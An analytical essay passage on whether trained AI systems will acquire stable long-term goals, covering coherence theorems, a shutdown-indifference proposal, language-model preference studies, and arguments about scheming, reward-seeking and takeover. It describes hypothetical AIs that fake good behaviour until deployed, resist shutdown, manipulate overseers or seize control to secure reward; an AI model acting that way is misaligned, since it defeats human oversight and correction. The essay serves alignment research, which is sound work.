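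The same trick can also make sense of an agent caught in a money pump. Byrnes describes a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. This looks self-defeating if the customer cares about which pizza to eat, but it makes sense if the customer enjoys making the waiter run back and forth and is paying for that.

Shah's result is compatible with Thornley's claim that agents with incomplete preferences cannot be expected-utility maximisers, though the two seem to conflict. Thornley starts from the agent's own preferences between outcomes, which may have gaps. Shah constructs preferences to fit the agent's behaviour, so these never have gaps.

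This is why it matters whether a system was built as a maximiser or merely described as one. The utility function for the reminder routine plays no part in how the routine works. An observer derived it from the routine's behaviour, so the observer can't use it to predict anything new, and it gives the routine no reason to prevent its own deletion. By contrast, a planner that stores a utility function and uses it to score forecasts can change what it does when it gets a new forecast. The coherence argument establishes at most that a system can be described as a maximiser, whereas the predictions about resources and shutdown are about planners.

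### What defenders reply

Some defenders of coherence theorems think Thornley defines the term too strictly. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title "just straightforwardly wrong" and wanted a stronger case against completeness. If "coherence theorem" means any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid some kind of self-harm, several of the theorems on Thornley's list qualify. This looser definition settles the dispute over the term, but it doesn't show that advanced AI would satisfy the theorems' axioms.

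A stronger reply is that avoiding losses is too low a standard for a very capable agent. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker concedes that an agent can be impossible to pump for money and still lack a utility function. To have one, the agent must also never pass up free money. The speaker expects AI powerful enough to end the period of acute danger to meet this condition too.

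Suppose Dana's assistant cares about her time and her money but has no exchange rate between them. On Monday it can save her 30 minutes by spending £10. On Tuesday it can save her £15 by taking up 20 minutes of her time. It has no preference on either day, so it may decline both offers. But accepting both would have saved her ten minutes and £5. An assistant that valued her time at 50p a minute would have accepted both, even if it considered each offer separately.

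An assistant that knew on Monday about Tuesday's offer could also have accepted both, since the package is better on both counts. Gaps in preferences therefore do the most harm when an agent doesn't know what offers will come later, which is normal in the world but excluded from Thornley's proof. This is a good reason to expect some pressure towards complete preferences, though training or design might resist it. The exchange rate that results could also be about a single user's travel as easily as about the whole future.

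Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends such a probabilistic version. She grants that an agent could be coherent without being goal-directed, but thinks coherence can make goal-directed behaviour more likely. This seems right, but how much more likely is an empirical question that we can't settle with the theorems.

Wentworth and Lorell answer Shah in *A simple toy coherence theorem* by considering an agent that values only the final state. Under that assumption, coherence rules out some behavior. Suppose a robot can go from one room to either the garden or the garage, and it chooses the garden. In another room with the same two exits and the same costs, it chooses the garage. Unless the robot is indifferent, no ranking of final places explains both choices. If rewards could also be assigned to the steps along the way, any choices could again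 be explained.

The coherence argument therefore depends on an extra premise, that the agent cares about how things end up. Training might well produce such an agent, since reinforcement learning often rewards results and customers want results too. But the evidence for this premise comes from training and markets, not from the agent's consistency.

### Preferences about how things are done

People care about more than how things end up. For example, they want to win without cheating, and to attend a football match as well as know the score. Byrnes distinguishes preferences about future states, especially states long after a course of action ends, from preferences that can depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action.

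The contrast matters most for shutdown. Byrnes calls an AI *corrigible* if it lets people switch it off or change its goals, repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, and doesn't try to get anyone to press the switch. In the 2010s researchers tried and failed to write a utility function over future states that would give an AI all these properties. Telling the AI to want whatever its human overseer wants does not obviously help, because the AI might resist shutdown and take the overseer's brain apart to learn more exactly what the overseer wants.

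Byrnes suspects that the whole approach is mistaken, because people's ability to turn off an AI when they want to is not a fact about some later state of the world. An AI whose only goal was for people to be in control eventually could take control now and hand it back in a century. Byrnes therefore sketches an AI that scores each plan on how many paperclips there will be in the end and on how well the plan fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. Such an AI would plan far ahead and invent things, but a plan to disable its off switch would score badly.

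Byrnes thinks the AI would also protect this arrangement, because a plan to rewrite itself without the second score would leave people with less control. The AI might still remove the score by accident, and nobody knows how well its idea of human control would apply in situations unlike any it had learned from. Byrnes treats this as an open problem.

A commenter on the post also objected that an AI that merely prefers histories in which the switch and the shutdown go together can satisfy that preference by manipulating people into not pressing the switch. People want the AI to shut down *if* they press the switch, which is a preference about what would happen in cases that may never arise. Scoring manipulation as a loss of human control might solve this problem, but only if the AI's concept of control covers the right cases.

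Byrnes accepts that an AI that cared only about future paperclips would make more of them than one that also cared about human control. But people have preferences about the future alongside other kinds and still invented rocket engines, so an agent with both can be highly competent. Byrnes still expects powerful future AI to act on preferences about the distant future, criticises people who hope to build such AI without them, and proposes adding other preferences alongside them.

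### An agent with no view on when it stops

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to make AI accept shutdown. *The shutdown problem* proposes training agents to lack a preference between any two *trajectories* of different lengths, where a trajectory is a whole course of events up to shutdown. Thornley (2025) develops the idea in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, where POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

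Suppose a company will switch an assistant off on either Wednesday or Friday. The assistant's work will be worth 20 if it stops on Wednesday and 100 if it stops on Friday. If the assistant does nothing, the chance of Wednesday is 90 per cent. Blocking the switch would reduce that chance to 10 per cent but take effort worth 5.

| | Stops Wednesday | Stops Friday | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
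| Leave the switch alone | 20 | 100 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 |
| Block the switch | 15 | 95 | 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 95 = 87 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch. Thornley proves that an agent satisfying POST and some other conditions maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each shutdown time is. For this agent, blocking the switch gives 15 instead of 20 at one shutdown time and 95 instead of 100 at the other. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the switch alone and continues its work.

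The assistant needs a gap between stopping on different days, rather than indifference. Suppose it were indifferent between stopping on Wednesday with 20 and stopping on Friday with 100, and also between stopping on Wednesday with 20 and stopping on Friday with 101. By transitivity, it would then be indifferent between 100 and 101 on Friday, so it would no longer care about doing its job well. With a gap, it can have no preference between the days and still prefer better work on each.

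The proposal depends on the earlier argument about the egg and the album. If competence forced all preferences to become complete, an agent would tend to lose these gaps as it improved, but Thornley's rule is a reason to think this need not happen. The proof doesn't show that training can produce such an agent. The example above also depends on blocking the switch having some downside for the agent. Without one, the agent would have no reason either to block the switch or to leave it alone.

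### Asking language models what they prefer

None of this shows how consistent real systems are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the consistency of choices made by 23 language models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, 18 of which had openly available weights. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 per cent, or a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias toward a particular letter.

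There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers sampled the most informative ones. They then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for instance, the language model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. Unlike the function in Shah's construction, this one can fail, because the researchers tested it on choices they had not used to fit it.

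A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. The chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes, as with A, B and C above, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for choices made by coin flip. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. Simple probes could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the preferences stayed much the same across seven languages and when the question came in the middle of a software task.

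Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of these values are alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models were also less favourable to outcomes in which their values changed, but they were mostly more averse to gaining power by force.

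The study supports the claim that models rank outcomes stably, which is part of what a standing goal requires, but it gives much less evidence that they act on the ranking. The researchers tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings, but naming a painting doesn't show that a model would work towards an outcome over weeks. The researchers say their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

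The format also hides some inconsistency. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome that was, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and show that averaging over both orders of the options makes the utility function fit much better. That is plausible, but averaging turns a choice that depends on the letter into a 50–50 split. A forced choice also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, though adding a small bonus to one option, as Thornley does with the egg, would help. Mazeika and colleagues instead treat greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, so their study hardly tests completeness, the axiom in dispute.

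### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency in a different way, by looking at what happens when models fail. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 otherwise also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They take bias as a sign that a system consistently pursues the wrong thing, and variance as a sign that it is a "hot mess".

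They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For the bugs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions may simply have been harder, so they also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were much more incoherent in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

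Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

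Averaging several answers lowers error-incoherence, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² is 4 and variance is 12, error-incoherence is 75 per cent. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 3 and error-incoherence to 43 per cent. The experiment with o4-mini, which averaged up to 32 answers, followed this pattern. An agent acting in the world usually can't average several attempts, because it can't undo what it did on the first one.

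Hägele and colleagues take all this as evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with coherence as most people understand it. It would rate a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias as almost wholly incoherent, however capable the model was, and a broken model that gave every question the same answer as perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that in another model family, Gemma 3, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions.

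A reply from the paper's side suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence, and promised revisions. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" and says that the effect of scale depends on the experiment.

The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, but its explanation is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more answers than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that measuring variance groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

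The choice of tasks is also a limitation. Bias can be measured only on tasks with a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that in their tasks the training objective matched what people wanted. They worry that where the two differ, bias would come to dominate as models improve. A hidden standing goal would also be unlikely to make a model answer a chemistry question wrongly, so finding no sign of one in these errors is only weak evidence that the model has none.

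The two studies suggest different futures, but their measurements do not conflict. Mazeika and colleagues asked which outcomes a model prefers, while Hägele and colleagues asked whether it fails at a task in the same way each time. A chess player may always want to win and still blunder differently in every game. Fitting one utility function to many repeated answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did, also smooths out the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. The same model could therefore have fairly steady preferences when asked about them and still fail inconsistently on long tasks. Developers are working hard to remove this inconsistency because customers pay for reliable work. If they succeed, the danger will depend on which goals the model reliably pursues.

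## What decides the goals of a trained model

Link 2 of the argument is that a model capable of difficult work will come out of training with standing goals. The pseudonymous writer Violet Hour disputed this in early 2024 in *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, starting with the question of when it makes sense to say that something has a goal.

Suppose a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it whenever a note sounds. An experimenter then starts it six steps away. The rat might walk three steps and paw the air, or walk six and press the lever. Anyone who expects it to reach the lever is treating it as an agent, which Violet Hour takes to involve expecting two properties. *Internal coherence* means that, in a given setting, the parts of a system all push towards the same end. *Behavioural flexibility* means that the system gets around obstacles to that end. A cactus has coherence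 without flexibility, because its spines deter animals but it keeps growing them in a greenhouse, where there are no animals to deter. An ant infected with a certain parasite lacks coherence, because it still forages for itself but every night climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it.

Violet Hour expects future AI models to have both properties, since customers want assistants that pursue a request and cope when something goes wrong. But a system can pursue a goal coherently in one setting and not in others. For example, the rat's pursuit of food in the laboratory doesn't show that it pursues any goal in every setting.

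Stories of AI takeover need two further assumptions. The *Preference Assumption* is that training will by default give a model preferences about outcomes that stay the same across contexts and concern what happens after the current episode. (An episode is one attempt at a training task, from the prompt to the score.) The *Planning Assumption* is that the model will plan for exactly the outcomes that score highly on those preferences. Violet Hour calls the pair "Consequentialist Planning". It amounts to planning for a standing goal, which is a much stronger condition than choosing actions for their expected outcomes.

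The gap between having goals and having a standing goal comes down to the order of two phrases. With e for an episode and O for an outcome, the claims are

∀e ∃O: the model pursues O in e

∃O ∀e: the model pursues O in e

A model can pursue some outcome in every episode without pursuing the same outcome in all of them, just as everyone in a town can have a favourite café without all preferring the same one. Gillen and Barnett argued in 2024 that powerful AI would optimise for outcomes. Violet Hour thinks their argument supports, at best, the weaker claim that a model pursues some outcome in each episode.

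How long a goal lasts is also a separate matter from whether it stays the same across tasks.

| | Differs from task to task | The same in every task |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with the episode | Win this game of chess | Get a high score on the current episode |
| Reaches past the episode | Get Dana to her meeting next Thursday | Keep Dana punctual for years |

Only the goal at the bottom right is a standing goal. Evidence that models can work towards a deadline next Thursday or the end of a six-month project bears on the bottom row, not the right-hand column.

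A commenter on the post asked whether harmlessness isn't itself a standing goal, since training builds it into the model and it concerns effects on the world. Violet Hour replied that the concept of harmlessness can shape every decision without the model representing a harmless world as something to bring about. When a child asks for help with code, for example, the model might use the concept to rule out some replies and favour gentle ones. The commenter saw no important difference between that and a preference for outcomes without harm, but the difference matters for the takeover argument. A model that only screens its own replies has no reason to gather resources to prevent harm elsewhere, and it has nothing to do until someone makes a request.

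### An obedient model and a schemer

Violet Hour compares two imaginary models that do equally well in training. One is a more capable version of today's assistants and does what people ask, helpfully, honestly and harmlessly. The other has a standing goal that nobody intended, and it behaves well so that it will be deployed and can pursue that goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this second pattern "scheming", also known as deceptive alignment. Carlsmith estimates the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use ordinary machine learning methods to train goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to scheme.

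The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made the most detailed case for expecting the schemer. It begins with a *simplicity argument*. Neural networks generalise well partly because training favours simple patterns over memorised answers, and Hubinger thinks the same bias favours long-term goals. "Keep Dana punctual" is shorter to specify than "keep Dana punctual until ten on Thursday and then stop caring". If a network represents limited goals as general goals with restrictions added, training will tend to leave the restrictions out.

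According to the *counting argument*, training seems more likely to produce a schemer than a model that truly defers to human values, because there are many more possible schemers. Deference requires a very specific aim, while nearly every long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well until it is out of its developers' control. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version, in which scheming deserves substantial weight simply because there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer.

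The two arguments are closely related, as one commenter explained in the discussion of Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Suppose a model stores its goal in 20 bits. A specification that fixes 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2^15 = 32,768 settings satisfy it. One that fixes 15 leaves 5 free, so only 32 settings satisfy it. More settings satisfy the simpler specification, so bits chosen at random would satisfy it 1,024 times as often.

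### What the extra machinery is for

Violet Hour objects to the simplicity argument by comparing what a schemer and a non-scheming model must each contain. Both need to turn a request into an objective, and both need a good understanding of how their developers want them to behave. The schemer also needs its standing goal, the reasoning that leads from that goal to good behaviour, and a way to detect when a takeover might succeed. None of these additions improves its score. The schemer would be the simpler model only if standing goals were very simple to represent, and Violet Hour finds no good argument that they are. Many goals have a built-in end, such as baking bread or winning a particular chess match, so a network can learn them without first learning an unending goal and then adding a time limit.

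Quintin Pope parodied the counting argument by applying it to image generators. A network asked for a picture of a boat could first draw a llama in its early layers, then erase it and draw the boat. There are endless possible llamas and only one straightforward way to draw the boat, so the counting argument implies that we should expect hidden llamas. Nobody expects them, because nothing in training would put them there. Likewise, the number of possible standing goals is irrelevant unless we already expect the model to have one.

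Belrose and Pope constructed a more serious parallel from an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of these assignments get all 992 right, and the share that also gets at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Going by these counts, the network should fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to generalise. Bad solutions are easy to find deliberately. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and arrived at a network with 98.5 per cent accuracy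 on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. With a die, we could give equal probability to each of the six faces or to every orientation, even though a die practically never comes to rest on a corner.

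Defenders of the counting argument reply that they never meant to count all functions equally. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. This answers the parody, but the argument then relies less on counting. Almost every possible guess about a coin's bias is wrong, yet after 600 heads in 1,000 flips we can still be confident that the true figure is near 60 per cent. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* made the same point, that a counting argument is valid only together with an account of which networks training favours.

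The analogy with addition also fails in one respect, because each new sum rules out some wrong functions, but more examples of good behaviour don't rule out any schemer. A competent schemer behaves well in all of them. The evidence that networks generalise to new problems of a familiar type is therefore less reassuring about what a model would do with a real chance at power. Another reply was that powerful AI will be able to deceive and plan for the long term anyway, so scheming needs no extra machinery. Even if that is right, a model could be able to plan for any goal without having one that stays the same. The counting argument gives some reason to think that a standing goal, if a model has one, will probably be the wrong one, but it can't establish that the model has one.

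Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that goals are separate parts of a model. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Raising N would lead the system to plans that happen to get low estimates, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating. It would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital's managers, even though one might describe it as wanting to avoid lawsuits. The example shows that a scoring function inside a system can be a poor guide to what the system will do, though Belrose and Pope admit that a learned search process would not be this simple.

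They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That seems too confident. The estimate depends partly on the claim that scheming takes chains of reasoning that are hard to fit into what is in effect a collection of shallow networks. But a model that writes out its reasoning can follow a much longer chain than a single pass through its layers allows.

### What keeps good behaviour consistent

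Yudkowsky's main challenge to this optimism is to ask how the obedient model works. It is easy to imagine a system that simply tends to do what people want, but a tendency needs a mechanism. Violet Hour pieced together an argument from Yudkowsky's remarks:

1. If a model reliably follows instructions in all sorts of contexts, then something in it must select those outputs over others, by a criterion that doesn't depend on the context.
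2. If the model does useful work, that criterion must take account of what happens in the world after the episode.
3. Effective thinking is a search for results that score well, so the criterion amounts to a fixed utility function. Small mistakes in it are likely to be fatal.

(Readers disagree about how strong a claim Yudkowsky intends. *Foom and Doom 2* interprets him as expecting superintelligence to act as a pure consequentialist by default, and a commenter there objected that this removes an important subtlety.)

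Violet Hour accepts that there must be a mechanism, and that the model will consider later consequences. But the fixed criterion could be to carry out the request within certain standards. The same criterion would then give the assistant different goals, such as getting Dana to her meeting on Monday and answering a chemistry question on Tuesday. The third step also assumes that a system is built to maximise a utility function if it can be described as maximising one.

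This reply seems to answer the claim that reliability requires a standing goal, but it doesn't show which criterion a given network has learned. "Do what the user asks" and "do what the rater will approve of" lead to the same output nearly all the time, and developers mostly see outputs.

Another argument is that a temporary goal could become a standing one. A model that wants something to happen next month has a reason to make sure it still wants it then, so it might protect the goal and make it permanent. Violet Hour grants that protecting a goal usually helps to achieve it. However, a sprinter can want a gold medal very much and still not poison the other runners, because winning isn't all she cares about. Similarly, if the model's goal of getting Dana to her meeting depends on a wider commitment to being helpful and honest, protecting that goal by deceiving her would violate that commitment.

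One commenter on the post doubted that a takeover requires a standing goal. Suppose a typo in a page of ordinary text makes one copy of a model start maximising paperclips. That copy breaks into other computers and gives the same page to more copies, adding a note on progress so far. The goal comes entirely from the prompt and would end with it, so the model keeps the prompt going. The scenario requires a model that pursues a prompted goal with no regard for anything else, so good standards would block it. But it shows that people could still be in danger even if link 2 fails.

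### Learning to want reward

Ajeya Cotra gave the best-known account of how ordinary training might produce a dangerous goal, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. In her scenario, a company called Magma uses human ratings to train a model called Alex on increasingly difficult work. Alex learns that it is a machine learning model, how Magma trains it, and how its raters think. The raters have predictable biases, so they sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood and penalise the truth. A model that works out what will earn the most reward and acts on it will therefore score higher than one that is simply honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Training reinforces this behaviour, and Alex learns to pursue reward. Once Alex is powerful enough, it can secure more reward by taking control from the people who provide it.

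The first half of the story needs little more than imperfect raters. Violet Hour's doubts are about the second half. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, known as REINFORCE, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ after an action a in situation s by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action, the gradient ∇ points in the direction that would make the action more likely, α is a small step size and R is the reward. The reward scales each parameter update and no longer exists once training stops. To seize power for the sake of reward, Alex would have to equate reward with something that exists outside training, such as a number in a particular data centre, and want that number to stay high forever. A model that cared only about its score on the current episode would do just as well in training.

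Violet Hour thinks training is more likely to produce a narrow flatterer, which would tell raters what they want to hear when there are ratings to win and otherwise fall back on whatever usually worked. Without ratings to win, it wouldn't try to do what raters would have scored highly, just as people who lose their religious faith don't generally devote themselves to what God would have wanted if he had existed.

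*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) puts such stories into a common framework. In this framework, a motivation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Three families of motivation do this as well as possible. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or influence over what the deployed model does, for its own sake. Schemers want something else that that influence would help them achieve later. *Kludges* are bundles of narrow motives, such as passing tests in one context and flattering the user in another.

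A model with the motives its developers intend scores lower wherever the reward is flawed. Suppose a coding task has 100 tests, three of which are mistaken. A model that wants to write correct code passes 97, while one that wants reward, or wants to be deployed, passes all 100. Training will favour the second model a little every time this happens.

This gives link 2 the kind of mechanism its critics ask for. Developers train models on varied tasks, and a general motive such as seeking reward applies immediately in a new environment, where a narrow motive doesn't help. Training should therefore shift influence from narrow motives to general ones. But following instructions is also a general motive, and training favors reward-seeking over it only where the reward departs from the instructions. The outcome depends heavily on how often that happens, and developers find it harder to prevent as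 tasks become more difficult.

Training also doesn't search every possibility. Many current models probably never learn certain tricks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them and so were never rewarded for them. The post compares predicting motives to Bayesian inference, because the odds between two motives depend on how plausible each was at the start as well as on how well it scores. If imitation of people makes an honest motive ten times as likely as a dishonest one at the start, and selection favours the dishonest one three to one, the odds still favour the honest motive ten to three. More reinforcement learning would shift the odds further toward the dishonest one.

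Developers test models before release, and this testing could remove reward-seekers but leave schemers. For example, developers could make a model a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward will accept and be detected, while one that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. It describes fitness-seekers as safer in many ways than classic schemers, though still a serious concern.

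### One goal around every skill

Writing about AI risk commonly assumes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work, will have a fixed goal. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist asked where this assumption came from. In the usual picture, an AGI has many skills and a "wrapper", an outermost loop that decides which skill to use and always serves the same final goal. The AGI's competence comes entirely from its skills, since wanting paperclips doesn't tell a system how to win at chess. People have general skills of this kind, and they outdid the other apes without a wrapper. Their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change.

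One answer to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* uses the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Any agent with a fixed goal would refuse to have it replaced. nostalgebraist had already accepted that point. It explains why such an agent would keep its goal, but not why training would produce one.

Another answer does explain how a mind with changing goals might make itself into a mind with one goal. In its example, Alice becomes a werewolf with quite different aims at every full moon. Human Alice has reason to chain the werewolf up or find a cure. If one of them keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off, both waste effort. They would do better to merge into a single agent whose goal is a compromise between theirs.

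The two Alices conflict because each cares about what happens while the other is in charge. An assistant whose goal for Dana ends on Thursday loses nothing by working for someone else on Friday, so the two goals don't conflict. Pressure towards a single goal should come mainly from long-term goals that overlap in time and compete for the same resources. AI agents that run projects for months would have more such goals than a chatbot does.

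Another reply suggests that people and trained networks have a spread of values, with different ones active in different situations, rather than a list of separate items. When existing values give no guidance, as when someone who believes in kindness has to choose between charities, the person looks for a new principle and checks it against the values they already have. An AI might do the same, and its values could overlap with ours without matching them exactly. The reply still holds that sufficiently intelligent parts of a mind would agree on a joint policy that looks as if it came from a utility function. It mainly disputes whether any human values would have a share in that policy.

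Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss a case in which developers train a research AI to prefer one scientist's style, using another model to grade its ideas. mattmacdermott expects this to change which ideas come to mind without adding to the AI's goals. Gillen replies that after six months such an AI might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, regard this as a weakness and practise until it had overcome it. If the style were part of its goal, the AI would keep the style. Similarly, an AI that avoids theft only because theft never occurs to it may lose that restraint as it becomes more resourceful, whereas one that cares about not stealing has a reason to keep it.

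A later reviewer of nostalgebraist's question thought that any tendency towards a fixed goal would be tiny compared with the influence of the goals people specify, because training data has mattered enormously for every AI system so far, including those that learn by playing against themselves. That is a good reason to distrust arguments that ignore how a system was trained, but it doesn't settle what happens when the training consists of long projects scored by their results.

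### What follows from imitating people

Imitating people can teach a network to plan, but each document has a different writer with different aims, so to imitate them well, the network has to change goals with the context. A fixed goal of its own would not help it do this, and would make the imitation less accurate whenever that goal influenced the output.

Michael K. Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind defend a strong version of this point in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They note that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they had it. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person, and advanced imitators will presumably be good ones. Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that a near-perfect predictor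 of people might still take over, most of which involve a goal-seeking part hidden inside the predictor.

In one of these, predicting well requires deciding what to think about next, so the predictor contains a part that makes these decisions in order to predict accurately. That part might realise that it could predict better with all the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part needs a model of what its own decisions do. So far, its decisions have only affected a computation that ends when the prediction comes out, and a model of just this computation explains everything the part has experienced. To think of taking over the world, it would need a more complicated model in which its decisions alter a physical machine on Earth and have effects outside that machine. Knowing a lot about Earth would not supply this model, because facts about what happens don't settle what would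 happen if the part decided differently. Since the part has no evidence for the more complicated model, it has no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world.

Yudkowsky has argued that anything able to simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must be able to do such reasoning itself. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that this reasoning takes a goal, a set of actions and their effects as inputs, and returns a plan, which the predictor uses to guess what the person will do next. If the plan is to have computers built by sending emails, nothing gets built until someone sends the emails.

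They also consider whether an imitator might mistakenly learn to "achieve X in the best possible way" because that is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". But no person has ever taken over the world as a precaution before pursuing a goal, and a predictor capable of doing so could also predict that people don't. Asking for a story in which a superintelligence takes over wouldn't produce a workable plan either, because the imitator would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to do it. This is reassuring about plans that are beyond people, but less so about crimes that people commit all the time, since a faithful imitator of a swindler would also defraud people.

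The remaining worry is a schemer, which could imitate people throughout training and stop afterwards. Cohen and Hutter divide such a network into a part that works out what a person would do and an agent that decides whether to pass the answer on. During training the agent only has to pass on every answer, which takes no intelligence. Training keeps adjusting all the parameters to improve the predictions, so it should gradually replace the agent with something useful. The agent cannot steer those adjustments, because it can only pass on or withhold answers.

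They don't regard this last argument as conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the same parameters serve both the agent and the imitation, training can't weaken one without affecting the other. They still expect the agent to weaken, much as a network that had learned to recognise both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognise music if it were then trained only on pictures. Their other replies depend less on the network's design, and together make a convincing case that accurate imitation does not by itself lead to a hidden standing goal.

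The case covers systems trained only to imitate. Cohen and Hutter contrast these sharply with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. They want regulators to restrict the spread of such agents. Today's assistants are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, and the paper offers no assurance about the goals that reinforcement learning might give them.

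## Experiments on how training changes a model's goals

Researchers can test some of these claims by training copies of a model on data that differ in one respect and comparing how the copies behave in situations outside their training data. These experiments mostly test link 3 of the argument, the claim that a model's goals will not be the ones its developers intended. They are weaker evidence about link 2, because few of them check whether a goal persists after the task ends.

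### A coin at the end of every level

The first clear demonstrations used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. The levels varied, so the agent couldn't memorise a route, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers later placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

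The reward was correct throughout, but during training an agent that pursued the coin would have scored the same as one that simply went right, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where the agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of a run of behaviour τ. Either an agent produced it while pursuing some reward R, or a "device" d produced it by following a policy with no goal.

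p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

The sums run over the possible rewards and the possible devices, and η is the prior plausibility of each. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. Shah's trick of inventing a utility function to fit any behaviour does little to undermine this definition if η gives such contrived rewards very little weight.

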